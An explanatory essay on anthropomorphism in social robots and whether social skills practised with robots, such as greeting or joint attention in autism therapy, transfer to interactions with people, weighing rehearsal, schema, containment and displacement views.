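# Anthropomorphism in social robots and the transfer of social behaviour from robots to people

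## What anthropomorphism and transfer are

A social robot is a physical machine built to interact with people through speech, gesture, gaze or touch. People readily treat such machines as if they had feelings and intentions. Psychologists call this anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to something that is not human. Therapists, teachers and researchers use social robots to help people practise greeting others, holding conversations, interviewing for jobs and reading emotions. They hope for transfer, meaning that the person will later use the practised skill with people when the robot is absent.

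Suppose a seven-year-old girl finds it hard to greet others. Twice a week she sits across a table from a small robot, which turns its head towards her, says hello and waits. She learns to look at its face and say hello back, and after a month she does so every time. Then a new classmate sits down beside her at school. If she looks up and greets him, the behaviour she learned with the robot has transferred to a person. She may also have anthropomorphised the robot, for example by thinking it was pleased to see her, but it is not obvious that this has any bearing on whether she greets her classmate.

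### The robot and the person looking at it

The girl's robot might well be NAO, a humanoid 58 centimetres tall. The textbook *Human–Robot Interaction* (Bartneck, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2024) calls it perhaps the most influential robot in the field, largely because it costs under 10,000 dollars, is robust and easy to program, and can be carried out of the laboratory. A humanoid like NAO has a head, a torso, arms and legs but is plainly a machine. Androids look much more human, and some, known as geminoids, copy a particular living person. Other robots look like animals, such as the baby seal Paro and the dog Aibo. Keepon is just two soft yellow spheres with eyes and a nose, yet people respond to it socially.

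Many of these robots are less autonomous than they appear. *Interactions With Robots* (Broadbent, 2016) describes the "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a hidden person operates a robot that participants believe to be autonomous. In studies of children with autism, a therapist in the same room often controls the robot.

Human-likeness is how closely a robot's looks, voice and movement resemble a person's, while anthropomorphism is an observer's attribution of human qualities to the robot. Researchers often use the two words interchangeably, and Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, argue that this has made results hard to interpret. When studies report that "anthropomorphic" robots bring some benefit, it is difficult to know whether the design or the attribution produced it. An engineer can change the design directly, but the attribution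 also depends on the observer.

People usually ascribe more human traits to a robot the more human it looks, but not always. In *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, Crowell (2019) showed 99 students a short video of a person chatting with a robot about what it could do and about college football. Some students saw the humanoid NAO, while others saw PeopleBot, which is about five feet tall with cameras, speakers and grippers, following the same script in the same voice. The students were more willing to ascribe human-like traits to PeopleBot. Crowell suspects that NAO's small size made it look like a toy, so the experiment is poor evidence that a human shape lowers anthropomorphism. It does show that a designer cannot tell from a robot's shape alone how far people will anthropomorphise it. The students also ascribed more human social qualities to a robot when they believed that a person was controlling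 it remotely, perhaps because they had the operator in mind.

### Why people see human qualities in machines

The most widely used explanation of when people anthropomorphise is the three-factor theory in *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007).

One is knowledge, which they call elicited agent knowledge. People know far more about being human than about being anything else, so that knowledge comes to mind when they meet something unfamiliar that acts. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on children and voice assistants, distinguishes two kinds of this knowledge, knowledge of oneself and knowledge of people in general. The girl knows what it is like to say hello and wait for a reply, so she may suppose that the robot is waiting in the same way.

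Another factor is effectance motivation, the wish to predict and control one's surroundings. Treating a thing as a person with reasons makes its next move easier to guess. In experiments that Broadbent reviews, people anthropomorphised agents more when the agents were described as unpredictable. The remaining factor is sociality motivation, the wish for company. Bartneck and colleagues cite research in which people who were chronically lonely, or who were made to feel lonely in an experiment, anthropomorphised robots more than people with enough social contact did.

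If the theory is right, the girl may come to see the robot less as a person over the month. According to the account of the theory in *Anthropomorphism* (Zlotowski, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2015), people explain a thing in human terms only until they have a workable understanding of it. The theory also implies that the children most likely to receive a robot for greeting practice, those with few friends, may be among the most inclined to see it as company.

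An older line of work studies conduct more than belief. From the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues ran experiments, under the name "computers are social actors", to test whether people follow the same social rules with an ordinary computer as they do with one another. In one experiment that Broadbent describes, people rated a computer's performance more highly when they answered the rating questions on that same computer than when they answered on another computer or on paper, much as one might soften a judgment given to someone's face. People also worked longer and more accurately on a task for a computer that had first helped them. Similarly, they gave more intimate answers to computers that had first "disclosed" more about themselves. Researchers call this telling of personal information self-disclosure and measure it by its amount and intimacy.

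Because the participants knew they were using a computer, Nass argued that people apply social rules mindlessly, out of habit. Later studies found similar habits with robots. For instance, German participants rated a robot as warmer when it had a German name and origin than when the same robot had a Turkish name and origin.

The habit has limits, though. When researchers repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment with a robot as the victim, every participant gave the maximum electric shock despite the robot's protests, compared with 65 per cent in Milgram's original experiment with a human actor. Broadbent suggests that the participants did not think the robot could feel pain. People can evidently be polite to a machine without believing it would mind rudeness. So we can infer little about what the girl believes her robot feels from her saying hello to it, or even thanking it.

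### Agency, experience and the rating scales

Mind attribution is the part of anthropomorphism that concerns mental states. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) examined whether people see minds as differing only in degree or in kind. They analysed 2,399 online surveys. In each, a respondent compared 13 characters in pairs on a single question, such as which was more capable of feeling pain. The characters included a baby, a dog, God and Kismet, a robot head with moving eyes, lips and ears.

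Gray and colleagues then looked at which of 18 mental capacities put the characters in a similar order, and found two groups. Experience, the capacity to feel, covered hunger, fear, pain, joy and seven others. Agency, the capacity to plan and act, covered self-control, memory, planning and four others. Kismet scored moderately on agency and low on experience. However, respondents had only a photograph and a few lines of text to go on, and the text was hardly neutral, since it called Kismet "sociable" and referred to "his own signals".

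The distinction matters because agency and experience correlate with different moral judgements. How much a character seemed to deserve punishment for causing a death correlated strongly with its agency (0.82) and weakly with its experience (0.22), while how painful it would be to harm the character correlated weakly with agency (0.26) and strongly with experience (0.85). The girl may think her robot chose to greet her if she credits it with agency, and that ignoring it would hurt its feelings if she credits it with experience. The second belief is closer to the reason parents give for greeting a classmate.

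Kara Weisman and colleagues ran four studies, whose abstract Bownds (2017) reprinted, and found three components rather than two, which they named body, heart and mind. The difference could matter for robots because the older scheme counts both hunger and joy as "experience", and a child might well grant a robot joy but not hunger.

Researchers who study robots have turned the capacities into statements for people to rate. In *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, participants rated statements about a robot called George, such as "George can experience fear" and "George can make plans", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Here too, the answers at first fell into three groups, with understanding emotions and morality in a group of their own. The researchers then set the analysis to produce two groups.

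The Godspeed questionnaire, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009, is broader and very common in the field. It has 24 pairs of opposites, and respondents mark a point between the two words in each. The pairs cover anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. Those for anthropomorphism include fake–natural, machinelike–humanlike and unconscious–conscious. Phillips and de Visser point out that the anthropomorphism pairs mix the robot's appearance with what people attribute to it. A robot could score higher because it moves more smoothly, without anyone thinking it has more of a mind.

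Both instruments measure a person's response to one robot at one time. Others measure a person's general readiness to anthropomorphise. The best known of these has 30 items about technology, nature and animals, and a 12-item version exists for children aged five to nine. *Who Sees Human?* reports that these differences between people are stable and predict how much moral care and trust a person extends to non-human agents. If a study gives only a Godspeed score, readers cannot tell whether a high score is due to the robot or to participants who anthropomorphise readily.

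Zlotowski and colleagues also question what questionnaire answers mean. A respondent who ticks "happy" for a smiling robot may be speaking as people do about characters in a novel, and might mean that the robot would be happy if it were a person. Few questionnaires let respondents explain this.

### Transfer and carry-over

Psychologists studied transfer long before there were social robots. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function upon the Efficiency of Other Functions* (1901), Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of paper shapes, then tested them on shapes of other sizes and forms. Only part of the improvement carried over. Thorndike concluded that practice at one task helps with another to the extent that the two share elements. On this view, practice does not strengthen a general faculty such as judgement or sociability.

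In both situations, someone or something says hello to the girl, she has a face to look at, and the right answer is a word or two. But the robot always speaks first, after the same pause and in a quiet room, whereas the classmate may say nothing, look away, or arrive while three other children are shouting. If she has learned "when the head turns and the voice says hello, look up and answer", a shy boy who keeps his head down will not trigger that response.

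The idea's weak point is that somebody has to decide what counts as an element. If elements are features of the robot, a more human-like face and voice would give the girl more to carry over. Elements could also include how she interprets the situation. She may greet the robot because she thinks it would like to be greeted. The common element is then her reason for greeting, which a plain robot might prompt as well as a lifelike one. A study of transfer therefore needs to measure both the robot's human-likeness, which matters most under the first definition, and the girl's anthropomorphism, which matters most under the second.

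Transfer is near when the new situation is much like the practice and far when it differs in many respects, with degrees in between. In *When and Where Do We Apply What We Learn?*, Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci (2002) proposed judging the distance by several factors together, including the physical place, the time elapsed, the purpose of the activity and the social setting. The girl shows near transfer if she greets the therapist in the practice room straight after a session. Greeting the new classmate in the playground three weeks later, with no adult watching, is much farther. Using eye contact to join a game, which nobody taught her, would be farther still. Greeting a second robot does not count as transfer to people.

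Carry-over is a wider term for any change, trained or not, in behaviour or attitude towards people that follows dealings with a robot. If the girl discovered that she could interrupt the robot without consequence and then started interrupting other children, that would be carry-over, even though nobody intended it. Other worries concern displacement and assimilation. Displacement is a shift of time or interest from people to the robot, as when the girl would rather stay in with it than go out to the playground. Assimilation is a shift in judgement that makes people seem more like the machine they have just been compared with.

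The girl's perfect record with the robot is weak evidence that the training works, because a robot is an easier partner than a child. It is more predictable and has a smaller range of actions, which Broadbent gives as the basic reason for using robots with autistic children. Practice therefore goes well because of features that a classmate lacks. Novelty can also inflate the results. In what Broadbent considered one of the strongest clinical studies up to 2016, children doing a shared task with a robot differed from children doing it with a person only in their eye contact, and she warns that even this may have been a novelty effect. In any case, eye contact during a session with a robot measures only behaviour towards the robot.

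To test for transfer, researchers have to observe the girl meeting people, preferably people who took no part in the training, both before and after the month of practice. Even then, a seven-year-old may greet people more readily after a month at school for reasons unrelated to the robot. Researchers therefore need to compare her with similar children who did not practise with a robot to tell how much of the change came from the practice.

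## The case that practice with a robot carries over to people

Researchers in two fields expect, for different reasons, that what people do with a robot will affect how they behave with other people. Autism researchers and therapists treat the robot as a rehearsal partner, so that someone who finds people difficult can practise a skill with something easier first. In psychology, Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, argue that anyone who sees a machine as conscious draws on the mental model they use for people, so kind or cruel conduct practised on the machine becomes more likely with people too. Unlike the rehearsal account, which needs a learner and a plan, this argument would also apply to casual behaviour, such as a teenager swearing at a robot in a shopping centre.

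### Rehearsal with an easier partner

When a classmate says hello, his face, voice, posture and gaze all change at once, and differently each time. Many autistic children find this hard to follow. Kerstin Dautenhahn, Ben Robins and others have used a humanoid robot called Kaspar with autistic children. Its designers gave it a plain face so that children could recognise its features and expressions easily, as Mengoni, Irvine and colleagues (2017) explain in *Feasibility study of a randomised controlled trial*. Dubois-Sage, Jacquet and colleagues (2024) reviewed 50 experiments in *People with Autism Spectrum Disorder Could Interact More Easily with a Robot*. They say that a robot is simpler and more predictable than a person, and can also motivate the learner.

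A robot's predictability helps only up to a point. Dautenhahn began testing a small mobile robot with autistic children in 1998, in the Aurora project. In *Roles and functions of robots in human society* (Dautenhahn, 2003), she reports that the first five children took more interest in the robot when it reacted to them than when it repeated a rigid routine, and that they coped well with not knowing exactly what it would do. So a good practice partner may be less predictable than a toy but more predictable than a classmate.

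Dautenhahn describes three roles for such a robot. As a playmate it lets the child practise turn-taking, as a mediator it gives children something to do together, and as a model it acts out social scenes for the child to watch. She tried the mediator role with only three pairs of children. In the most socially able pair, an adult showed one child how to chase the robot, and that child then taught the other. In the least able pair, one child dominated and the two competed for the robot. Each pair behaved much as they did elsewhere, which suggests that the robot let them use the social skills they already had but didn't improve them.

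She also considers some attachment to a robot playmate useful, because an interested child practises for longer. But she cautions that a strong attachment to a robot mediator could be counterproductive, since a successful mediator eventually "disappears" and the children carry on without it.

A robot can also present one social cue at a time, which human therapists find very hard to do. In *Using social robots to study abnormal social development*, Scassellati (2005) points out that a therapist can switch off a robot's smile and gestures, let the child practise with its head movements alone, and then add the other cues in layers. He hoped such a robot would serve as a "social crutch", but acknowledged that nobody had yet shown a skill passing from a robot partner to a human one. In his pilot study, 13 young children, seven of them autistic, sat across a table from ESRA, a simple robot face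 that woke up, asked a few questions and went back to sleep. The children touched it, talked to it and smiled at it, which is good evidence that a robot can hold a child's attention. But the pilot is poor evidence that the child is practising conversation, because ESRA had no sensors and could not respond to anything the children did.

Hirokazu Kumazaki and his colleagues in Japan make a rather different case, based on anxiety. For *Android Robot-Mediated Mock Job Interview Sessions for Young Adults with Autism* (Kumazaki, Warren and colleagues, 2017), they gave seven unemployed autistic adults a ten-minute mock interview with an android on each of three days, without teaching them how to answer. They recruited only people with social anxiety because they assumed the interviews would work mainly by reducing anxiety rather than building skill. Therapists call this exposure, where a person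 faces a feared situation in a controlled form until it becomes less frightening.

Exposure requires a robot that is at least a little frightening. The participants' levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, rose on their first day with the android, compared with an interview with a human the day before. Kumazaki and colleagues suggest that moderate arousal may help autistic people to engage. That may be right, but it fits poorly with the common claim that robots help because they are unthreatening. A child learning to greet people may need a calm partner, while an adult who knows what to say but panics may need a realistic one.

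### One training session

Robot sessions for children mostly follow a routine that therapists used without robots. The girl from the earlier example might be practising joint attention, which means looking where someone else is looking or pointing.

*Comparing the effectiveness of robot-based to human-based intervention in improving joint attention* describes a study in which CommU, a robot with large movable eyes, greeted the child, asked a question such as "Do you like juice?" and then cued the child by looking left or right for three seconds. The child succeeded if she turned to the correct target in that time.

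If the child does not turn, the robot gives more help. *Examining joint attention with the use of humanoid robots* describes robots that first turn only the head and then, if the child misses the target, turn the head again and point. Therapists call this series of steps a prompt hierarchy. As the child improves, they withdraw the prompts until she responds without any, which is called "fading". *Promoting Social Engagement With a Multi-Role Dancing Robot for In-Home Autism Care* describes fading and a prompt hierarchy for dancing, in which the robot first gives spoken encouragement, then adds gestures, and finally offers a joke as a short break.

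*Information and communication technologies-based interventions for children with autism spectrum conditions* reviews a trial in which NAO gave children four sessions of about ten minutes each. When a child looked at the target, a ten-second musical clip from a children's television programme played as a reward. The clip also played once the prompts had run out, so a child who never looked still saw it. This probably kept the sessions pleasant, but it weakened the link between looking and being rewarded. The researchers recorded how often each child eventually found the target and how much prompting the child needed.

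Finally, the robot adjusts the difficulty of the task to the child's performance. For *Improving social skills in children with ASD*, Scassellati, Boccanfuso and colleagues (2018) placed a robot in the homes of 12 families for a month of daily half-hour sessions. A child moved up a level in a game after getting more than 75 per cent of the answers right, moved down a level after getting less than 25 per cent right, and otherwise stayed at the same level.

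Fading is the most convincing reason to think this practice would help the girl with her classmate, because classmates rarely point, repeat themselves and then play a video. A child who responds to a slight turn of the head has learned to use a cue that people give. Moving up a level in a game is less persuasive, since the child is still playing with a robot. The rehearsal argument therefore also needs steps that lead from the robot to people. Scassellati and colleagues built in one such step by having a caregiver sit with the child. They had the robot look at the child, then at the screen and then at the caregiver, hoping the child would follow its gaze to the caregiver's face. Mengoni and colleagues planned games in which a child would have to interact with the therapist to play with Kaspar. They also planned to withdraw the robot in phases from any child who became too attached to it.

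The robot's appeal can also distract children from the skill it is meant to help them practise. Dubois-Sage and colleagues report that in some studies autistic children showed less joint attention with a robot than with a person, possibly because they kept looking at the robot instead of the target.

### A partner that never objects

Autistic adults have raised the more basic objection that an agreeable robot prepares people for partners who are easier to deal with than real ones. For *Co-Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults* (2026), Zohar, Benhamou and Laban held a 90-minute online session with five autistic men aged 18 to 52. The men liked the idea of rehearsing in private, but one complained that AI systems always agree and apologise, so users come to expect more success than they will have with other people. Another pointed out that a real person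 may object, or even swear.

As a remedy, they proposed a robot that argues back. They wanted to choose its character, such as a government official or an 80-year-old man, and practise holding a position against it without hurting the other side. Before each session, the user would name a goal, such as seeming reliable to an interviewer, and the robot would give feedback on that goal. They also wanted the robot to give less help over time, and one compared it to training wheels on a bicycle.

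This is a good reply, because a robot that is patient in the first week can be impatient in the sixth. Kumazaki, Muramatsu and colleagues (2019) found another way to bring back some human awkwardness. In *Role-Play-Based Guidance for Job Interviews Using an Android Robot*, autistic participants worked in pairs, where one was the interviewee and the other played the interviewer by operating the android.

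However, each step towards a realistic partner weakens the case for using a robot, and by the final steps a volunteer or a fellow learner might do just as well. The rehearsal view is therefore most plausible for people who get stuck at the beginning, such as a child who will not look at a therapist at all. The session with the five men does not show how many people get stuck there, because it produced a list of requirements and nobody practised with a robot.

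Zohar and colleagues also question the goal, citing Damian Milton's "double empathy problem", the idea that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other and that the autistic person is not solely at fault. If so, a programme built entirely on non-autistic manners may teach people to hide their autism and do them some harm. A skill could then transfer perfectly without helping the learner much.

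### Schemas and habits

Guingrich and Graziano are concerned with chatbots, voice assistants and social robots, and take no position on whether any of them is conscious. They care about what users perceive. Their argument rests on schemas, which are mental models that come to mind when we meet something and guide how we deal with it. Someone's schema of a conscious being might include the expectations that it has wishes and that insults hurt it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

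1. People ascribe consciousness to human-like machines, often automatically.
2. A person who does so activates much the same schema as when dealing with another person.
3. Conduct practised while that schema is active becomes more likely when it is active again.
4. Other people activate the schema, so the practised conduct becomes more likely with them.

The first premise is weakest on experience, which the argument most needs. Guingrich and Graziano themselves note that people credit robots with agency more readily than with experience, and that experience probably matters more for seeing something as conscious. A user who thinks a robot can plan but cannot suffer has activated only part of the schema.

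One objection to the second premise is that people put social robots in a separate category between machines and humans. Guingrich and Graziano reply that the category people name when asked may differ from the schema they use during the interaction. This is plausible, since people are polite to computers even when they know they are computers. But it makes the premise harder to test, because researchers can't find out which schema participants are using just by asking them.

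In the most relevant experiment cited, Velez and colleagues had 184 people play a video game with a partner. Some believed the partner was human and others that it was a computer. Each then played a prisoner's dilemma with a stranger, a game in which both players do well if they cooperate but each is tempted not to. When the partner had been helpful, those who thought it was human were more generous to the stranger. Those who thought it was a computer expected less in return and gave less.

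Guingrich and Graziano take this as support for their view, since kindness carried over only when people believed it came from a human mind. The support is limited because the participants had received kindness, whereas the schema argument is about conduct that people practise themselves. The labels "human" and "computer" also differ in more than consciousness. For example, people may feel indebted to a person who has helped them but not to a program. The result also gives no direct evidence that dealing with a machine can make anyone kinder to people.

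For the third premise, Guingrich and Graziano rely partly on a study by Garg and Sengupta, who followed 18 families with voice assistants for an average of 58 weeks. Children who gave commands loudly and aggressively sometimes used the same tone with friends and family. One parent thought their son expected shouting to work on his parents because it worked on Google's assistant. But a child can learn that shouting gets results without thinking the device is conscious. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare children who shout equally often but differ in whether they think the device has feelings.

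Research on other kinds of behaviour also suggests that carry-over is conditional. Manoli and Pauketat (2023), in *Moral Spillover in Human-AI Interaction*, review how moral attitudes and behaviour pass from one setting to another. In the environmental studies they cite, one good habit led to another more often when the two were similar, such as switching off a light and switching off a computer. One good habit also often led people to intend to adopt another without doing so. So the girl may feel friendlier towards her classmates after a month with the robot and still not greet them.

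### Practice or relief

People who favour letting users mistreat machines sometimes expect that someone who comes home angry and insults a chatbot will vent the anger and be gentler with the family. Guingrich and Graziano call this effect "relief", meaning that doing something to a machine leads people to do less of it to other people, and they use "practice" for the effect of doing more. In their example of practice, the chatbot never retaliates, so the user learns that lashing out has no consequences and starts doing it to people.

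Luria and colleagues (2020) proposed machines for relief, which they call cathartic objects. One is a cushion that vibrates when someone stabs it with a sharp tool. The more tools the user sticks into it, the harder it shakes, until the tools fall out. Another is a human-like bust that reacts as if in pain when people throw knives at it. Luria expects a lifelike reaction to bring more relief than an ordinary pillow could. If Guingrich and Graziano are right, the same reaction makes the object more dangerous, because users may then see it as having a mind that suffers.

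The evidence on venting counts against the relief theory. Guingrich and Graziano cite studies in which venting failed to reduce later aggression and sometimes increased it. In one, writing down angry feelings did not relieve the anger, and neither did writing to the person who had caused it. Therapists do let patients express anger, but they then train them to handle it.

Guingrich and Graziano go too far when they conclude from this that bullying a chatbot would only increase aggression towards other people. Venting may bring no relief and still do no harm, and many people may simply insult a machine and forget about it. Even when venting does make people more aggressive, it could be because it keeps them thinking about what made them angry. Punching a pillow would then have the same effect, without anyone needing to see a mind in the pillow. The studies are therefore strong evidence against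 the idea that venting brings relief, but only weak evidence for the schema explanation.

### From carry-over to moral protection

If cruelty to robots does make people crueller to one another, we have a reason to discourage it even if robots feel nothing. Immanuel Kant made a similar argument about animals in the eighteenth century. He held that we have no direct duties to animals, because they are not rational, but that cruelty to them dulls the sympathy we need for dealing with people. In his lectures on ethics, he said that a man who has his dog shot when it is too old to work does not wrong the dog but damages his own humanity.

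Kate Darling, a researcher at MIT, argued in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (2012) that people respond to lifelike robots somewhat as they respond to animals, so the law might protect such robots from abuse as it protects animals. She observed that parents who stop a toddler from kicking a robot pet worry partly about the cost of the toy and partly about how the child will behave elsewhere.

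Guingrich and Graziano agree that moral protection for AI is worth considering, whatever AI's moral status. But they call regulating how people treat it "a non-starter", because no politician could survive proposing to jail someone for abusing a chatbot. They would rather regulate design. For instance, Siri used to answer a sexual insult with "I'd blush if I could", but Apple changed it so that it now declines to respond. They also suggest an agency could test new systems for psychological effects before release, as regulators do with drugs.

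Robert Nozick made the main objection to Kant's argument in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If harming animals is not wrong in itself, he asked, why should it brutalise someone who keeps the difference between animals and people clearly in mind? He doubted that butchers commit more murders than other people. The objection is stronger for robots, because the difference between robots and people is much clearer. Someone who smashes a robot may have ignored only a recording, and so may not have learned to ignore real pain as someone who tortures a dog has.

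Guingrich and Graziano answer that people do not keep the difference in mind. If users automatically see minds in machines, knowing the difference will not protect them. But this reply applies only to people who see a mind in the machine. The participants who gave a robot the maximum shock in the repeat of Milgram's experiment may well have seen none. According to the schema argument, such people have practised little that would carry over to humans. A law against abusing robots might therefore apply mostly to people whose abuse does the least harm to others.

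The argument also depends entirely on how behaviour carries over. If venting on robots made people gentler, the same reasoning would support giving people robots to abuse. Even a real effect might be too small to justify a criminal law, though it could still justify changing a voice assistant's replies. Design rules are therefore easier to defend, but it isn't obvious what good design is either. Guingrich and Graziano praise chatbots for never growing tired or upset during a conflict, but the autistic men in Zohar's session thought a very similar quality would leave them unprepared for real people.

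### What each view implies about human-likeness

On Thorndike's reasoning, a lifelike robot gives the learner more to carry over to people, but it may also bring back the difficulties that made people hard to practise with. Kumazaki, Muramatsu and colleagues (2019), in *How the Realism of Robot Is Needed for Individuals With Autism*, had 23 autistic people aged 17 to 25 do one interview with an android and one with a human. On average, they were more motivated to train with the android. But participants who found the android more human tended to be less motivated to train with it (a correlation of −0.53), and the correlation was stronger for how emotional it seemed (−0.64). Kumazaki and colleagues still favour androids, because the purpose of the training is to cope with people.

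Everyone in this study met the same android, so the correlations concern anthropomorphism and we can learn little from them about the robot's design. The wording of the question may also explain part of the result. Participants said how motivated they were to train with the android compared with a human, and someone who finds the two much alike has little reason to prefer either. The study is at least compatible with starting with a plain robot, moving to a more lifelike one and finishing with people, as the rehearsal view would suggest.

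Guingrich and Graziano argue that human-likeness matters only insofar as it leads someone to see the machine as conscious, a link they later examined in a 21-day experiment with a chatbot. If they are right, a plain robot that a child believes has feelings should produce more carry-over than an android she sees as a puppet.

The two views differ most clearly in what they predict for two girls who practise greeting the same robot equally often, when only one of them believes it is pleased to see her. If only rehearsal matters, both should be about equally likely to greet a new classmate. If Guingrich and Graziano are right, the girl who believes the robot has feelings should greet the classmate more readily than the other girl does. Their view also predicts that she will interrupt the classmate more, if both girls have got used to interrupting the robot.

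## The case that it stays with the robot or does harm

The girls may also greet the classmate no more readily than before, or both may greet him less. Critics of social robots give three reasons for expecting this: the girls learn only how to deal with a robot (containment), easy company makes them less keen on difficult company (displacement), or the robot makes them think less of people (assimilation). Critics often combine these into a fear that robots will "replace" people, but a child could gain nothing from the robot without losing anything, or could see her friends as often as before and think less of them.

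### Learning the robot's format

The containment argument is that a robot's simplicity removes what the child needs to learn, whereas on the rehearsal view it is a help that the therapist can later take away. A classmate who looks at his shoes and mumbles "hi" may be shy, bored or talking to someone else. Much of the skill of greeting lies in guessing which, and risking a wrong guess. The robot's hello always means the same thing, so a hundred greetings give the child no practice in guessing.

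Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement Is Not Transfer*, describe a "predictability trade-off". A consistent partner is less of a strain for children, but they also need to learn to tolerate uncertainty, which they can't practise with a completely predictable partner. One guardian in their trial of Qrobot, a desktop robot shaped like a cartoon penguin, described a boy who answered the robot's questions about emotions accurately but often seemed confused or indifferent when his younger sister cried.

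The anecdote proves little, because plenty of children ignore a crying sister, but it illustrates how a skill could stay with the robot. In a robot's quiz, the question is clearly about emotion and has a right answer. At home, even if the boy knows the word "sad", he has to notice that the crying calls for a response, stop what he is doing and decide what to do. Meng and colleagues call this pattern "siloing" and contrast it with a "handoff", in which the child takes what began with the robot and uses it with people.

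The best objection is that designers can build in the transfer from robot to people, for example with games that include a caregiver or therapist, like those of Scassellati and Mengoni. Meng and colleagues themselves suggest ending each activity with a task, such as having the child tell a caregiver what they noticed about a face, and asking parents each week whether the child has used a skill with a person. The commercial robot Moxie already had something similar. *Your Parental Co-Pilot*, a sales page from its maker, Embodied, advertised "missions" meant to get children to engage with adults, siblings and peers. Moxie also used a language model to hold conversations, so its conversations were much less fixed than those of a robot with a few recorded phrases.

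Someone who believes in containment could accept all this but reply that the parent or sibling now supplies the uncertainty. The robot now serves to arrange practice with people, and a card with instructions might do the same. Varied wording also doesn't make a robot uncertain in the way that matters, because if the girl misreads the robot, it asks again, whereas a classmate may walk off and tell his friends. This is a strong reply to the claim that a robot can teach greeting by itself, but a card may not interest a child who gets stuck at the very beginning.

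### Company that asks little

Sherry Turkle, a psychologist at MIT, has made the best-known case for displacement. She starts from the observation that people often feel a robot cares about them if it makes eye contact, follows their movements around a room and gestures in a friendly way. *Authenticity in the age of digital companions* (Turkle, 2007) describes a study in which 30 children aged 5 to 13 met Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT. Brian Scassellati, who had led Cog's development, then showed each child how it worked, reducing it to a long list of instructions scrolling down a screen. Within minutes the children were competing for its attention again. Explaining to the girl how the robot works may therefore do little to stop her becoming attached to it.

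The next step in the argument is that attachment to a robot requires little of the person. Turkle introduced robots to residents of nursing homes in Massachusetts, among them a 74-year-old man who kept a robot baby doll called My Real Baby in his room. He wished it were smarter, because he would rather discuss his problems with a robot than with a person. "The robot wouldn't criticize me," he said. The doll needed feeding and soothing, and residents liked it partly because it made them feel wanted, but its owner could always meet its needs. Turkle (2011), in *Alone Together*, says that some residents at times seemed to prefer a robot with simple demands to a person with more complicated ones.

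Turkle thinks this changes what people want from each other. Someone used to company without criticism will find criticism harder to take, so they may avoid people who offer it and get less practice in putting up with it. In her *Preface to the 10th Anniversary edition of Reclaiming Conversation*, Turkle argues that we need friction in conversation because we come to understand people by dealing with the ways they differ from us. By 2023 she was applying the argument to chatbots. The Harvard Gazette's *Why virtual isn't actual, especially when it comes to friends*, published that year, reports her concern that they make people less willing to feel vulnerable or to respect vulnerability in others.

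Children may have more to lose, because they are still learning to deal with people. *Artificial Intimacy* (Cooperman, 2026), an essay on Turkle's new book of the same name, compares a child who slowly wins the trust of a scared puppy with one who says something nice to a furry robot pet and gets instant affection. Turkle rejects the rehearsal view in *Alone Together*, where she doubts that robots can be "first steps toward more complex encounters" and argues that vulnerable children are the ones who most need relationships that model mutuality.

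Meng and colleagues propose a similar mechanism for autistic children, which they call the "comfort trap". A robot is predictable, undemanding and always available. These qualities calm a child but also reduce the need to practise with people. One mother in their trial said her son retreated to a corner to play with the robot when guests visited. He presumably felt better there, but he had not greeted anyone. Avoidance tends to sustain anxiety in the same way, since leaving a frightening situation brings relief and makes leaving more tempting the next time.

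The trial's results fit this account. Children who kept the robot for eight weeks became less anxious, while children whose families put it away became more socially motivated, according to guardians who knew that the robot had gone. But Meng and colleagues present the comfort trap only as a hypothesis, because they didn't measure how well the children tolerated uncertainty or how the children spent their time. They also regard the relief from anxiety as a real benefit. The trap depends on the robot being soothing, so it would not apply to something like Kumazaki's android interviews, which participants found stressful at first.

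The main objection to displacement is that time with a robot need not replace time with people. A lonely child may have little company to lose, and the robot may replace only television. Turkle's own fieldwork supports the objection, because the residents she studied evidently still wanted human company. Over years of visits, most residents who could choose between a robot and a conversation with one of her researchers chose the researcher. In one home, she had the impression that the women put up with the robot because an attractive young man came with it.

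One reply is that a robot can lead other people to offer its user less company, whatever the user would prefer. Turkle describes a 53-year-old man who visited his mother in a nursing home several times a week and had always hated leaving her there. Once she had Paro, the robot seal, on her lap, he found it "easier to walk out that door". It was enough that he saw the robot as company, whatever she thought of it. Parents might likewise arrange fewer visits from other children if their daughter seems content with her robot. But Turkle does not say that the man visited less often, so the case shows only how displacement could begin.

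Meng's trial does not settle this point either. Of the 18 families who put the robot away and completed the study, 11 reported more shared activities and nine reported more tablet or television time. The children may therefore have improved because their parents gave them more attention, rather than because the robot was gone. Meng and colleagues answer that attention is part of what a robot changes in a household. That is a good answer if the parents had been doing less with their child since the robot arrived, but if they were only making up for taking away a favourite toy, the trial is not evidence of displacement.

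### When the maker shuts down

A child who depends on a robot may also depend on the company that runs it. Moxie, a small blue robot with an expressive face, relied on servers that its maker, Embodied, paid for. According to Aftermath's *AI Company That Made Robots For Children Went Bust*, it cost 799 dollars and Embodied designed it with autistic children specifically in mind. In 2024 Embodied announced that it was closing, after a prospective backer withdrew at short notice. The heise online article *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt* warned that the robots would become lifeless dolls within days.

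*What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?* (Rowlands, 2026) quotes an article about the closure that Sara Harrison wrote for *MIT Technology Review* in August 2026. The quoted passage describes online videos of distressed children, including one who wailed that she didn't want Moxie to leave. A parent wrote that their autistic child was devastated. We can't tell from such posts how many children felt this way, since parents whose children weren't upset had little reason to film them.

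Closures like this are not unusual. IEEE Spectrum's *Anki, Jibo, and Kuri* discusses three home robot ventures that failed. Anki had reportedly raised more than $180 million and sold a robot for only $250. Replacing a lost robot may not help, either. Turkle gave 30 children Furbies, which are furry talking toys, to take home. When the toys began to break, most of the children refused a replacement and wanted their own Furby "cured".

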